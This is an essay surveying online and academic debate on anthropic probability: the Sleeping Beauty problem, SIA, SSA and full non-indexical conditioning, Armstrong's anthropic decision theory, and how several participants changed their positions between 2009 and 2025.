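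Armstrong treats the Presumptuous Philosopher in the same way. If the philosopher is selfish and doesn't care whether his copies win their bets, he should bet at even odds. If he is a total utilitarian, he should accept enormous odds in favour of the larger universe, because so many copies win if he is right. In the doomsday case, an average utilitarian prefers a ticket that pays £1 on an unrelated event to one that pays £1 if humanity survives, even though both are equally likely to pay. If survival and doom are equally likely, and the totals are the earlier 200 billion and 100,000 billion humans, she values the first ticket about 250 times as highly. Her only reason is that a pound raises the average less in a larger population, though her choice looks like a fear of doom.

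Identical copies are bound to choose alike, but ADT also has to cover people who differ. Armstrong defines a "linking" as a restriction on the joint decisions two people could reach. A linking is self-confirming if it becomes true when both people believe it. Two identical Beauties who share a belief about their choices will reason the same way, so the belief that they will choose alike comes true and the belief that they will choose differently is false. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of each world.

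Suppose each Beauty works for a shared cause but has a 50 percent chance of valuing the ticket 5p more because she likes its colour. They can still count on choosing alike if the price is below 2/3 of a pound or more than 5p above that. At prices in between, assuming that they will agree could lead one to buy and the other to refuse. Armstrong doesn't specify how people with different interests should divide the gains from cooperating, so the theory is incomplete for them.

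### Can her bets reveal her credence?

Armstrong gives a general reason why bets like Neal's can't settle the dispute. Beauty's price depends both on her credence and on whether she counts her copies' purchases as effects of her decision. If all the winnings go to a shared cause, her top prices are:

| | Counts only this purchase | Counts every copy's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 2/3 | 4/5 |

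A thirder who counts only this purchase has a 2/3 chance of gaining 1 − *x* and a 1/3 chance of losing *x*. A halfer who counts every purchase has even chances of gaining 2(1 − *x*) or losing *x*. Both will pay up to 2/3, because the halfer's doubled stakes after tails have the same effect as the thirder's doubled odds of tails. This is why evidential decision theory (EDT), which recommends the act that would be the best news about everyone's choices, generally leads to the same decisions with SSA as CDT does with SIA.

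A commenter objected in a later thread that the match is trivial, because anyone allowed to rescale the stakes in each world can make any two probabilities lead to the same bet. Armstrong more or less agreed, but said that sharing responsibility was not just a trick. If ten people must all vote yes for a policy to pass, each could claim to have made the whole difference or a tenth of it, and it is hard to see what would make one claim correct rather than the other.

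The match also has exceptions. *cdt edt udt* describes one in a variant of the absent-minded driver problem, where a driver faces two identical exits and can't remember whether she has already passed one. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so she should keep driving. But if she uses CDT with SIA and her policy is to take every exit, she is certain that she is at the first one. She expects that if she drove on, she would take the second exit and get 0, so she sees no reason to change. UDT compares the two policies as wholes and picks driving past both.

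### Selfish Beauties

In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), Armstrong has selfish Beauties pay up to 1/2, as average utilitarians do. After tails, each Beauty gets 1 − *x* whether she counts only her own gain or averages it with her copy's, so Armstrong saw no difference between the two cases.

Dai thought this was wrong. He asked what a Beauty created by the incubator should pay for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, once she is told that she is in Room 1, where the first person always wakes. Armstrong replied that before hearing her room number, she would commit to paying up to 2/3 if she is in Room 1, since after tails there is a 1/2 chance that she is in the other room and pays nothing. Once she knows she is in Room 1, she cares only about the person there and will pay at most 1/2. So someone could sell her a ticket valid only in Room 1 for nearly 2/3, then buy it back for just over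 1/2 when she learns where she is. Armstrong accepted that she can be exploited in this way, known as a money pump, unless she sticks to her earlier commitment.

Dai added an example in which nobody is copied. Someone tosses a coin, tells 99 people the true result and tells one person the opposite. If you hear "heads", surely you should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads. But if you are selfish and average only over the people you might be, meaning everyone who heard "heads", a ticket priced at *x* dollars has an average gain of 1 − *x* after heads and an average loss of *x* after tails, so you would pay at most 50 cents. Armstrong got 99 cents by averaging over all 100 people. Dai pointed out that averaging over everyone in the incubator case would give the informed Beauty a price of 2/3, not 1/2, so Armstrong seemed to need a different average for each case.

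The 2017 revision distinguishes physical from psychological selfishness. Suppose the two people the incubator might create are Beauty and Snow White. After heads it creates one of them, with equal chances, and after tails it creates both. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty, so she ignores the outcome in which only Snow White exists. The most she will pay for the tails ticket, *x*, satisfies (1/2) × (1 − *x*) = (1/4) × *x*, so *x* is 2/3. A psychologically selfish Beauty will pay up to 1/2, because after heads she cares about whichever of the two exists, since that person has the same mind.

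This answers Dai if Beauty is physically selfish. The Room 1 ticket then matters to her only if she is alone after heads or in Room 1 after tails. Each has a starting probability of 1/4, so she pays up to 1/2 both before and after learning her room, and nobody can money-pump her. In the case of the hundred people, she pays up to 99 cents. But a psychologically selfish Beauty still pays up to 2/3 before learning her room and only 1/2 after. Physical selfishness is awkward too, because Beauty must plan as if she might never have existed, and Armstrong doubts that ignorance about oneself can extend that far. He also thinks selfishness is unstable, because agents who could redefine their own selfishness would want to.

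Dai was also unsure about selfishness. UDT does not naturally accommodate it, because two copies following one policy care equally about both, while two copies of a selfish human would each favour themselves. In *Where do selfish values come from?* he considered freezing selfish values as they are, restoring them to an earlier state, or keeping a decision theory that seems irrational. He concluded only that selfishness may raise as many hard problems as altruism.

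### Do beliefs need a decision theory?

Katja Grace, who had specialised in anthropic reasoning, wasn't convinced that the subject belonged with decision theory. Dai had written in 2001 that anthropic reasoning can't exist apart from a theory of decision, because without one nothing constrains it and one might as well believe anything. Grace replied that Bayes' rule constrains beliefs whatever one does with them. She found it troubling, but not fatal, if a belief made no difference to any conceivable decision. She also trusted her sense of which acts are reasonable less than her knowledge of probability and logic, since people are strongly motivated to justify what they already want to do.

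Dai asked what justifies Bayes' rule, and argued that it fails exactly when people are unsure which observer they are. Grace answered that this showed only that the rule gives bad results when combined with a poor decision theory. The green marbles example supports her point, because the update is clearly right even though it seems to lead to a clearly wrong decision.

Another commenter complained that Dai had invented UDT to understand anthropic reasoning but had mostly hidden the problem. Dai replied that he had openly said UDT turned it into a problem of ethics. The commenter still thought some anthropic questions must have definite answers. If someone copies you repeatedly, the commenter argued, you will remember seeing certain results with certain frequencies, and it should be possible to predict those frequencies.

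Dai answered with an example in which an experimenter repeatedly makes two copies, labelled B and C, of a man labelled A. In each round all three guess whether they are A, and for each correct guess a further copy of the guesser gets cake. Then everyone except the original A disappears, and the next round begins. The survivor remembers being A every time, yet guessing "not A" gets cake for twice as many copies. The commenter said that killing observers to change the frequencies was cheating. If someone repeatedly tosses a coin and kills you on heads, you will remember only tails if you survive, but before each toss you should still give heads a probability of one half.

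More fundamentally, Armstrong wasn't sure that "what will I see?" always has an answer. Suppose two identical copies of you will soon merge into one. An outside observer can describe everything that happens without saying whether you have a 50 percent chance of dying. Such cases make it less obvious what an anthropic probability is about, but the original Sleeping Beauty problem doesn't involve merging.

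### Updating and counting copies too

In the table of ticket prices, a thirder who counts every copy's purchase pays up to 4/5, more than the ticket is worth to the shared cause, because she counts the second waking twice, once in her probability and again in the number of purchases. Many people on LessWrong took this as a reason for followers of EDT not to make anthropic updates.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano showed that the trouble doesn't depend on the number of observers. Suppose a calculator that is right 99 percent of the time displays "true" for a mathematical statement you had thought equally likely to be true or false. Someone offers you a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. At 99 percent, this is a terrible bet. Now suppose *N* copies of you across a large universe use such calculators, and you care about their total winnings. If the statement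 is true, 0.99*N* of them see "true" and win $1 each. If it is false, only 0.01*N* see "true", and they lose $10*N* in total. Updating to 99 percent and then counting copies gives 0.99 × $0.99*N* − 0.01 × $10*N*, a gain of about $0.88*N*. With the starting probability of 1/2, the same bet loses about $4.50*N*. Christiano concluded that a follower of EDT should use the starting probabilities and let the count of copies take the place of updating.

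A commenter extended this with a $10 lottery ticket that has a 1 percent chance of winning $100. You buy one and commit to making a thousand copies of yourself if it wins. Under SIA, your chance of having won rises to 91 percent, because most of the people you might now be are in the world where you won. If you follow EDT and want to give as much as possible to charity, you expect the plan to raise $91, so you prefer it to donating the $10.

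In 2024 Anthony DiGiovanni defended combining EDT with anthropic updates, starting with a pair of bets that seem to refute the combination. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $15.20 on heads and loses $14.90 on tails. At each waking, she can take another that loses $19.90 on heads and wins $5.10 on tails. With a fair coin, the Sunday bet is favourable. When she wakes, SIA gives tails a probability of 2/3, and EDT counts the winnings from both tails wakings, so she expects to gain about $0.17 (2/3 × $10.20 − 1/3 × $19.90). But if she takes every bet, she loses $4.70 however the coin lands.

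DiGiovanni replied that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will see that the bets together lose money and commit to refusing the later one. If she can't, she has to choose from her position on waking, and it is no objection that the choice looks bad from her position on Sunday. He also thought it bizarre to choose beliefs to suit a decision theory. Someone unsure whether EDT is correct would have to adjust their probability for the coin landing heads to match, and adjust it again if they became more selfish. Refusing to update doesn't always prevent sure losses either. In 2017, Vincent Conitzer described a case where a follower of EDT suffers one anyway.

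One critic compared using SIA and EDT together to adding the red twice when mixing purple paint. There may be good arguments for adding it before the blue and for adding it after, but they are not a reason to do both. DiGiovanni answered that SIA is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do. That is fair, and it means that a bad bet doesn't refute SIA. But a Beauty who couldn't commit herself on Sunday still loses money, and she can work out on waking that her reasoning will cost her $4.70 whether the coin landed heads or tails.

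Dai also worried that most agents able to change how they decide would have given up anthropic updates long ago, to stop their later selves from acting against their wishes. If updating is correct, it would be strange for almost nobody to do it. DiGiovanni replied that this wouldn't be strange, because those agents' earlier selves had bound them not to update, and no earlier self had bound him.

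## Who changed position between 2012 and 2024, and why?

Of the main posters, Stuart Armstrong changed his mind most often, and he usually said why. By 2011 he no longer believed his 2009 argument for SIA. He said its flaw was, roughly, that he hadn't considered cases like Psy-Kosh's marbles, and he worked through cousin_it's version. In it, ten people who care about the same charity agree on a plan before a coin toss. Heads makes one of them, chosen at random, a "decider", and tails makes nine of them deciders. If every decider says yes, the charity gets $100 after heads or $1,000 after tails. If every decider says no, it gets $700 either way.

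As with the marbles, saying yes looks bad beforehand, when it raises $550 on average compared with $700 for no, but good to a decider, who is 90 percent sure of tails and expects yes to raise $910. Armstrong answered that the right choice depends on who benefits. If all ten people care about the donation, they should say no. If it matters only to those who turn out to be deciders, they should say yes. Each person has a 45 percent chance of being a decider with the coin landing tails, and a 5 percent chance of being one with it landing heads. Planning to say yes is therefore worth 0.45 × $1,000 + 0.05 × $100 = $455 to each person, while planning to say no is worth 0.5 × $700 = $350.

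Armstrong's hundred rooms resembled the second version, because people who die or never exist get nothing from a survivor's bets. So a selfish survivor may be right to bet as if the probability were 99 percent, but that doesn't make SIA the only consistent rule.

### A rule that counts every memory

In the comments on Armstrong's 2011 post, someone asked why he didn't prefer Radford Neal's rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC). The commenter was almost certainly AlephNeil, who had argued for 1/3 using the symbols alpha and beta. The commenter mentions having written a post on UDT, and the forum's entry *updateless decision theory* lists one by AlephNeil.

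Under FNC, you update on everything you observe and remember, however trivial, but state it without words such as "I" and "now". Beauty therefore updates on the fact that somebody in the experiment woke with exactly her present thoughts and sensations, including, say, an itch in her left foot, rather than on the fact that she is awake now. Any one waking is very unlikely to match all of that, so the two wakings under tails have almost twice the chance of producing a match as the single waking under heads. Her credence in heads is therefore very close to 1/3.

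AlephNeil liked what FNC does to the doomsday argument. Suppose heads creates one person, who lives on Monday, and tails also creates a second person, who lives on Tuesday. When the Monday person learns what day it is, SSA raises her credence in heads to 2/3, so she expects the world to end that night. Under FNC, her evidence is that someone with her experiences lived on Monday. That was equally likely whether the coin landed heads or tails, so her credence stays at 1/2.

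AlephNeil pointed out that this needs no decision theory. If she cares about the Tuesday person as much as herself, she should give up one piece of chocolate to guarantee him two if he exists. If she is selfish, she should give up none, but it would be very odd to conclude from this that she thinks he can't exist.

Armstrong replied that he used to be a great believer in FNC, but that its answers change over time for no good reason. Suppose there is either one copy of you or a hundred identical copies, with equal probability, and each copy is about to toss a coin 20 times. Somebody with your experiences exists either way, so FNC gives each possibility 1/2. After the tosses, you remember one of about a million possible sequences. The chance that anybody saw that sequence is about one in a million with one copy and about a hundred in a million with a hundred, so under FNC you are now 99 percent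 sure that there are a hundred. Any other sequence would have had the same effect, so you knew before tossing that you would become this sure, even though the tosses have nothing to do with the number of copies.

AlephNeil gave up FNC, along with the idea that every sensible version of the Sleeping Beauty problem has one right answer, in a comment that began, "OK, I recant and denounce myself". AlephNeil had suggested giving everybody an endless supply of random digits from the start, so that no two people would ever have identical experiences. But it was hard to find any independent reason for doing this, and minds might also divide gradually, as in a story by Yudkowsky. AlephNeil thought gradual division would allow a series of Sleeping Beauty problems running smoothly from one where the answer is clearly 1/3 to one where it is clearly 1/2. Armstrong admired the change of mind and said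 he had taken much longer to give up SIA and FNC himself.

He had written up the objection by January 2019 in *Anthropics*, a short post whose subtitle calls FNC inconsistent. If every copy forgets all but the last toss, your confidence that there are a hundred copies falls back from 99 percent to about 67. With a hundred copies, at least one almost certainly remembers the result you do, while a single copy had a 1/2 chance of getting it.

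One commenter said that this predictable shift in credence also occurs in Sleeping Beauty, where a thirder knows in advance which way her credence will move. Another replied that Beauty's case involves amnesia, while the shift in the coin-toss case happens without amnesia or new copies. Winkler's example of Fred and the snow siren doesn't help full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) either, because Fred had lost track of the time and someone who has just tossed a coin 20 times hasn't.

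### Armstrong accepts several answers

By 2018 Armstrong had forgotten about FNC and reinvented it, and Wei Dai reminded him of the earlier idea. In *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, Armstrong argued that FNC, SIA and SSA all lead to paradoxes and that anthropic probability is therefore not a coherent concept.

In his example against SIA, someone tosses a coin, then duplicates you immediately if it lands tails or after a minute if it lands heads. During that minute, SIA gives 2 to 1 odds for tails. Once there are two of you either way, the odds return to even. You know in advance that the odds will change this way, even though the coin has already landed.

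Under SSA, you can apparently change the odds on a coin toss that has already happened. Suppose heads created one copy of you and tails created a hundred, and you know you are the last. SSA favours heads by 100 to 1, because a single copy is certain to be the last, while each of a hundred has a 1 percent chance. Now suppose you can pull a lever that creates 9,999 more copies if the coin landed heads and does nothing otherwise. After you pull it, you are one of 10,000 in the heads world but still one of a hundred in the tails world, so SSA favours tails by 100 to 1. A commenter objected that this works only if your reference class includes the later copies.

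Another commenter defended SIA with a thought experiment in which two apartments each contain one copy of you, and you think you are equally likely to be in either. A minute later, someone creates another identical copy in the first apartment. The commenter suggested that you should now think you are more likely to be there, although you have seen nothing new. A third commenter said that you have lost information, because you knew you were the original before the copying and don't know it afterwards. Armstrong replied that a duplicate remembers everything the original knew. I still don't think the odds have to stay the same in this case, because the rule against predictable changes of credence was made for one person reasoning over time.

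By January 2019 Armstrong had changed his mind again. In *Anthropic probabilities*, he accepted that anthropic probabilities exist, and that different ones are "answering different anthropic questions". He had also noticed that the supposed paradoxes all have non-paradoxical counterparts in decision theory.

Armstrong (2021), in *Anthropics*, a longer post subtitled "different probabilities, different questions", explained this with a dark tunnel. There are 99 cars in the right lane and one in the left, and you are driving one of them. Your chance of being in the left lane is 1 percent, whether you take the proportion of all possible drivers or average the proportion across possible worlds. Now suppose a coin decides how many people exist in the tunnel, with one after heads and 99 after tails. If nobody exists outside the tunnel, the answers are:

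| What you count | Rule | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| All possible people in the tunnel | SIA | 1/100 |
| The average proportion in each possible world | SSA | 1/2 |
| The average proportion, among people with exactly your experiences | FNC | 1/2 at first, then close to 1/100 |

This also explains why FNC is unstable. It is SSA with a reference class of people whose experiences match yours, and that class shrinks as you see more.

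Armstrong thought the doomsday argument confused two such questions. Suppose an investor keeps investing all her money until she loses it, with a 90 percent chance each time of multiplying it by ten and a 10 percent chance of losing everything. About 90 percent of all the coins she ever has will be lost the first time she invests them, even though each investment has only a 10 percent chance of failing. In the same way, most humans could live shortly before extinction even if extinction is unlikely in any given century.

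A month later, Armstrong (2021) defended SIA as fairly ordinary in *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence*. If you have no exact duplicates, SIA multiplies each theory's prior probability by the chance that you would exist if the theory were true, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. A stranger who asked whether you existed and heard "yes" would update the same way. So SIA favours a theory with many observers only if that theory makes your own existence more likely.

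The poster dadadarren objected that it matters how the stranger finds out, and that SSA gives the right update if the stranger picks someone at random from the people who actually exist and happens to pick you. Armstrong agreed that how you learn a fact changes what you can infer from it, but said this was true of any fact. In his 2021 posts, he wrote more favorably about SIA than he had in years, but he did not return to his 2009 view. When people asked him for the real anthropic probability, he asked what they meant by probability.

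### Carlsmith and the million blue jackets

Joe Carlsmith argued in a four-part series in 2021 that SIA is better than SSA, but he did not say that it is correct. In his main example, God tosses a fair coin and creates one person in a red jacket if it lands heads, or one person in a red jacket and a million in blue jackets if it lands tails.

When you wake in the dark, SIA makes tails 1,000,001 times as likely as heads, because you could be any of 1,000,001 people in the tails world but only one in the heads world. SSA gives even odds. When the lights come on and you see that your jacket is red, SIA returns to even odds, because each world has one person in a red jacket. SSA now favours heads by 1,000,001 to 1, because a person in the tails world would almost certainly be wearing blue.

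Both rules therefore make you nearly certain about the outcome of a fair coin toss at some point, and Carlsmith thought this greatly weakened the Presumptuous Philosopher objection. Suppose humans know that they live at the exact centre of the universe, and two theories disagree about how much inhabited space surrounds them. Nobody in that surrounding space could be human, so under SIA the philosopher should wait for the physicists' experiment. But if SSA counts everyone in the universe, it strongly favours the theory with less inhabited space.

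Carlsmith thought SSA's overconfidence was worse. In one of his examples, God has created only you, in a red jacket, and is about to toss a coin to decide whether to create a million people in blue jackets. Under SSA, you should be almost certain that the coin will land so that nobody else is created. In a more extreme example, a boulder is rolling towards a puppy, and you, the only person in existence, firmly commit to creating a trillion more people if the boulder doesn't swerve. Under SSA, you should then expect it to swerve.

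SIA has its own version. You set up a machine that will make a trillion copies of you in sealed white rooms if the boulder swerves, then enter a white room yourself. Beforehand you expect the boulder to hit the puppy, but once inside you are almost certain it swerved. When you come out, you will probably find the puppy dead. Carlsmith admitted that this mistake is predictable, but said it is the mistake of someone who really is in a very unlikely position.

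He called the Presumptuous Philosopher a strong candidate for a "good bullet", an unpleasant conclusion worth accepting because the alternatives are worse. He compared it to the repugnant conclusion in population ethics, the claim that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any number of very happy ones. He thought philosophers had got into worse trouble by trying to avoid that conclusion no matter what else they had to accept.

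The philosopher reasons as the thirder does, but with larger numbers. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands. The coin and the day then give four equally likely cases. If she learns that she isn't in the heads-and-Tuesday case, three remain, and the probability of heads is 1/3. Carlsmith found it hard to accept this reasoning and then reject it when the numbers grow. He still didn't insist that people accept the philosopher's conclusion, only that they keep it open as a possibility.

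Infinite worlds bothered Carlsmith more. As Bostrom had pointed out, SIA assigns probability 1 to the universe being infinite, but it gives no way to compare one infinite world with another. If God presses a button that makes infinitely many copies of you, once after heads and twice after tails, Carlsmith could not say whether you should still favour tails by 2 to 1. He took some comfort that expected utility theory and total utilitarianism also have trouble with infinities. That is a reason not to single SIA out, but SIA still gives no clear advice in infinite universes, the only kind to which it assigns any probability.

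### Halfers who reject the random draw

dadadarren (2020), in *Anthropic Reasoning and Perspective-Based Arguments*, and other posts, rejected a step that SSA and SIA share. Both rules treat you as if somebody had drawn you at random, and disagree only about the pool. dadadarren thought that nobody had drawn anyone. Beauty knows which waking is "now" because she is having it, and "now" is not a sample of her wakings. On this view the probability that today is Monday has no value, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

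*Which Questions Are Anthropic Questions?* starts with a case in which someone knocks out a hundred people with gas and puts each in a random numbered room, so each has a 1 percent chance of being in Room 1. dadadarren held that if an incubator instead creates one person in each room, the probability that an occupant is in Room 53, for example, does not exist. One reader, in *an intro to anthropic reasoning using the boy or girl*, complained that this puts too much weight on the word "randomly". Another, commenting on *Which Questions Are Anthropic Questions?*, asked why calling a problem anthropic should change how probability works.

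I think the readers have the stronger argument. If each of the hundred occupants buys a ticket that pays $1 in Room 53, the group loses money at any price above one cent, just as it would if someone had shuffled the occupants first. dadadarren can say that the one cent isn't a probability, but it serves the same purpose in deciding whether to buy.

A commenter on Armstrong's May 2021 post tried to defend one half without counting copies. Each time you wake, you can start a shorter experiment that finishes before the next memory wipe, then another inside that one, and keep a running score. If you always guess tails, the commenter said, you will be right about half the time. Armstrong accepted this as one way to keep score. But each tails produces two wakings, and both can lead to further experiments with their own scores. If every score counts equally, two-thirds of the results are tails,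 so a thirder learns nothing new from the example.

Ape in the coat argued for the halfer position in a long series of posts in 2023 and 2024. Probability theory starts with a list of outcomes, exactly one of which happens in each run of an experiment. As Vladimir Nesov had objected in 2010, the two tails wakings aren't separate outcomes, because both happen in the same run, so it is a mistake to assign each its own share of the probability. On this view, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 both when she wakes and when she learns that it is Monday. This avoids neq1's problem with the probability tree, where splitting tails into two quarters means that heads rises to 2/3 when Beauty learns that it is Monday.

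In *Beauty and the Bets* (2024), Ape in the coat argued that to reach the same betting odds as halfers, thirders have to change the values they assign to outcomes as well as the probabilities. Suppose Beauty is a thirder and bets $1 on heads at even odds on Sunday. When she wakes, she gives heads a probability of 1/3 and seems to expect a loss of 33 cents, so she might pay to cancel a fair bet. To avoid this, she has to split the $1 tails loss between the two wakings, which makes her expected value 1/3 × $1 − 2/3 × $0.50 = 0. A thirder can reply that splitting the loss is only a way to account for one bet shared by two wakings.

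The best reply to the argument about outcomes uses a second coin. The researchers toss two coins and wake Beauty unless both show heads. Then they put her back to sleep, erase her memory of any waking, turn the second coin over, and apply the same rule again. As in the original problem, she wakes once if the first coin landed heads and twice if it landed tails. Whenever she is awake, the coins show heads-tails, tails-heads or tails-tails. These are equally likely and only one can be true at a time, so she should assign probability 1/3 to heads on the first coin.

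The commenter who gave this argument said it used no information about "now". I doubt that, because after tails the second coin shows both faces during one experiment, and only the face it is showing *now* rules out the other. But the argument does rebut the charge that thirders can't list outcomes properly. They can list the outcomes at a given moment, while Ape in the coat wants a list for the whole experiment.

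### Readers who changed their minds

Someone asked LessWrong readers directly whether they had ever moved from one half to one third, or the other way. Only a handful answered:

- One had always leaned towards 1/3 but thought a bet that pays once per experiment supported 1/2 equally well. A comment that did the arithmetic showed that it didn't, and the reader settled on 1/3.
- One went from 1/3 to 1/2 and back, then noticed the inconsistency and was no longer sure that the question made sense.
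- One had switched after a few private messages with a friend but couldn't remember the arguments.
- One "inveterate thirder" became a halfer.

The last of these had been reading about repeated bets that make a few copies of you enormously rich and leave most of them bankrupt. The average payoff is high, but the rich copies can't share their money with the others. This person therefore came to distrust adding up Beauty's winnings across wakings, and then turned to an example with two jars, one containing one red ball and the other two. If you draw one ball from one jar, you learn nothing from its color about which jar it came from. But after tails Beauty has both wakings, so a thirder would pool all three balls before drawing one.

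In another thread, a confident halfer accused thirders of "gross epistemic malpractice" and asked for arguments against 1/2. One commenter replied that a probability should match how often something is true among all the situations you might be in. If two-thirds of houses are blue and you don't know which house you are in, the chance that it is blue is 2/3, and the commenter argued that the same reasoning applies to wakings. Another said that awakenings are the right thing to count because the researchers are asking Beauty, not someone watching the coin. The halfer ended up "much less confident" and mostly confused. A different halfer was unmoved, objecting that you can wake twice in one experiment but can't be in two houses at once.

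Philosophers still disagree about the answer too. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, defends one half by asking which plan for revising her beliefs would make them most accurate, given that Beauty will lose her memory. Ackermans objects that this way of judging accuracy has very counterintuitive consequences. He argues that Beauty, while dreaming, should assign 1/4 to each of the four combinations of coin and day, then rule out heads and Tuesday when the researchers wake her, which leaves heads with 1/3.
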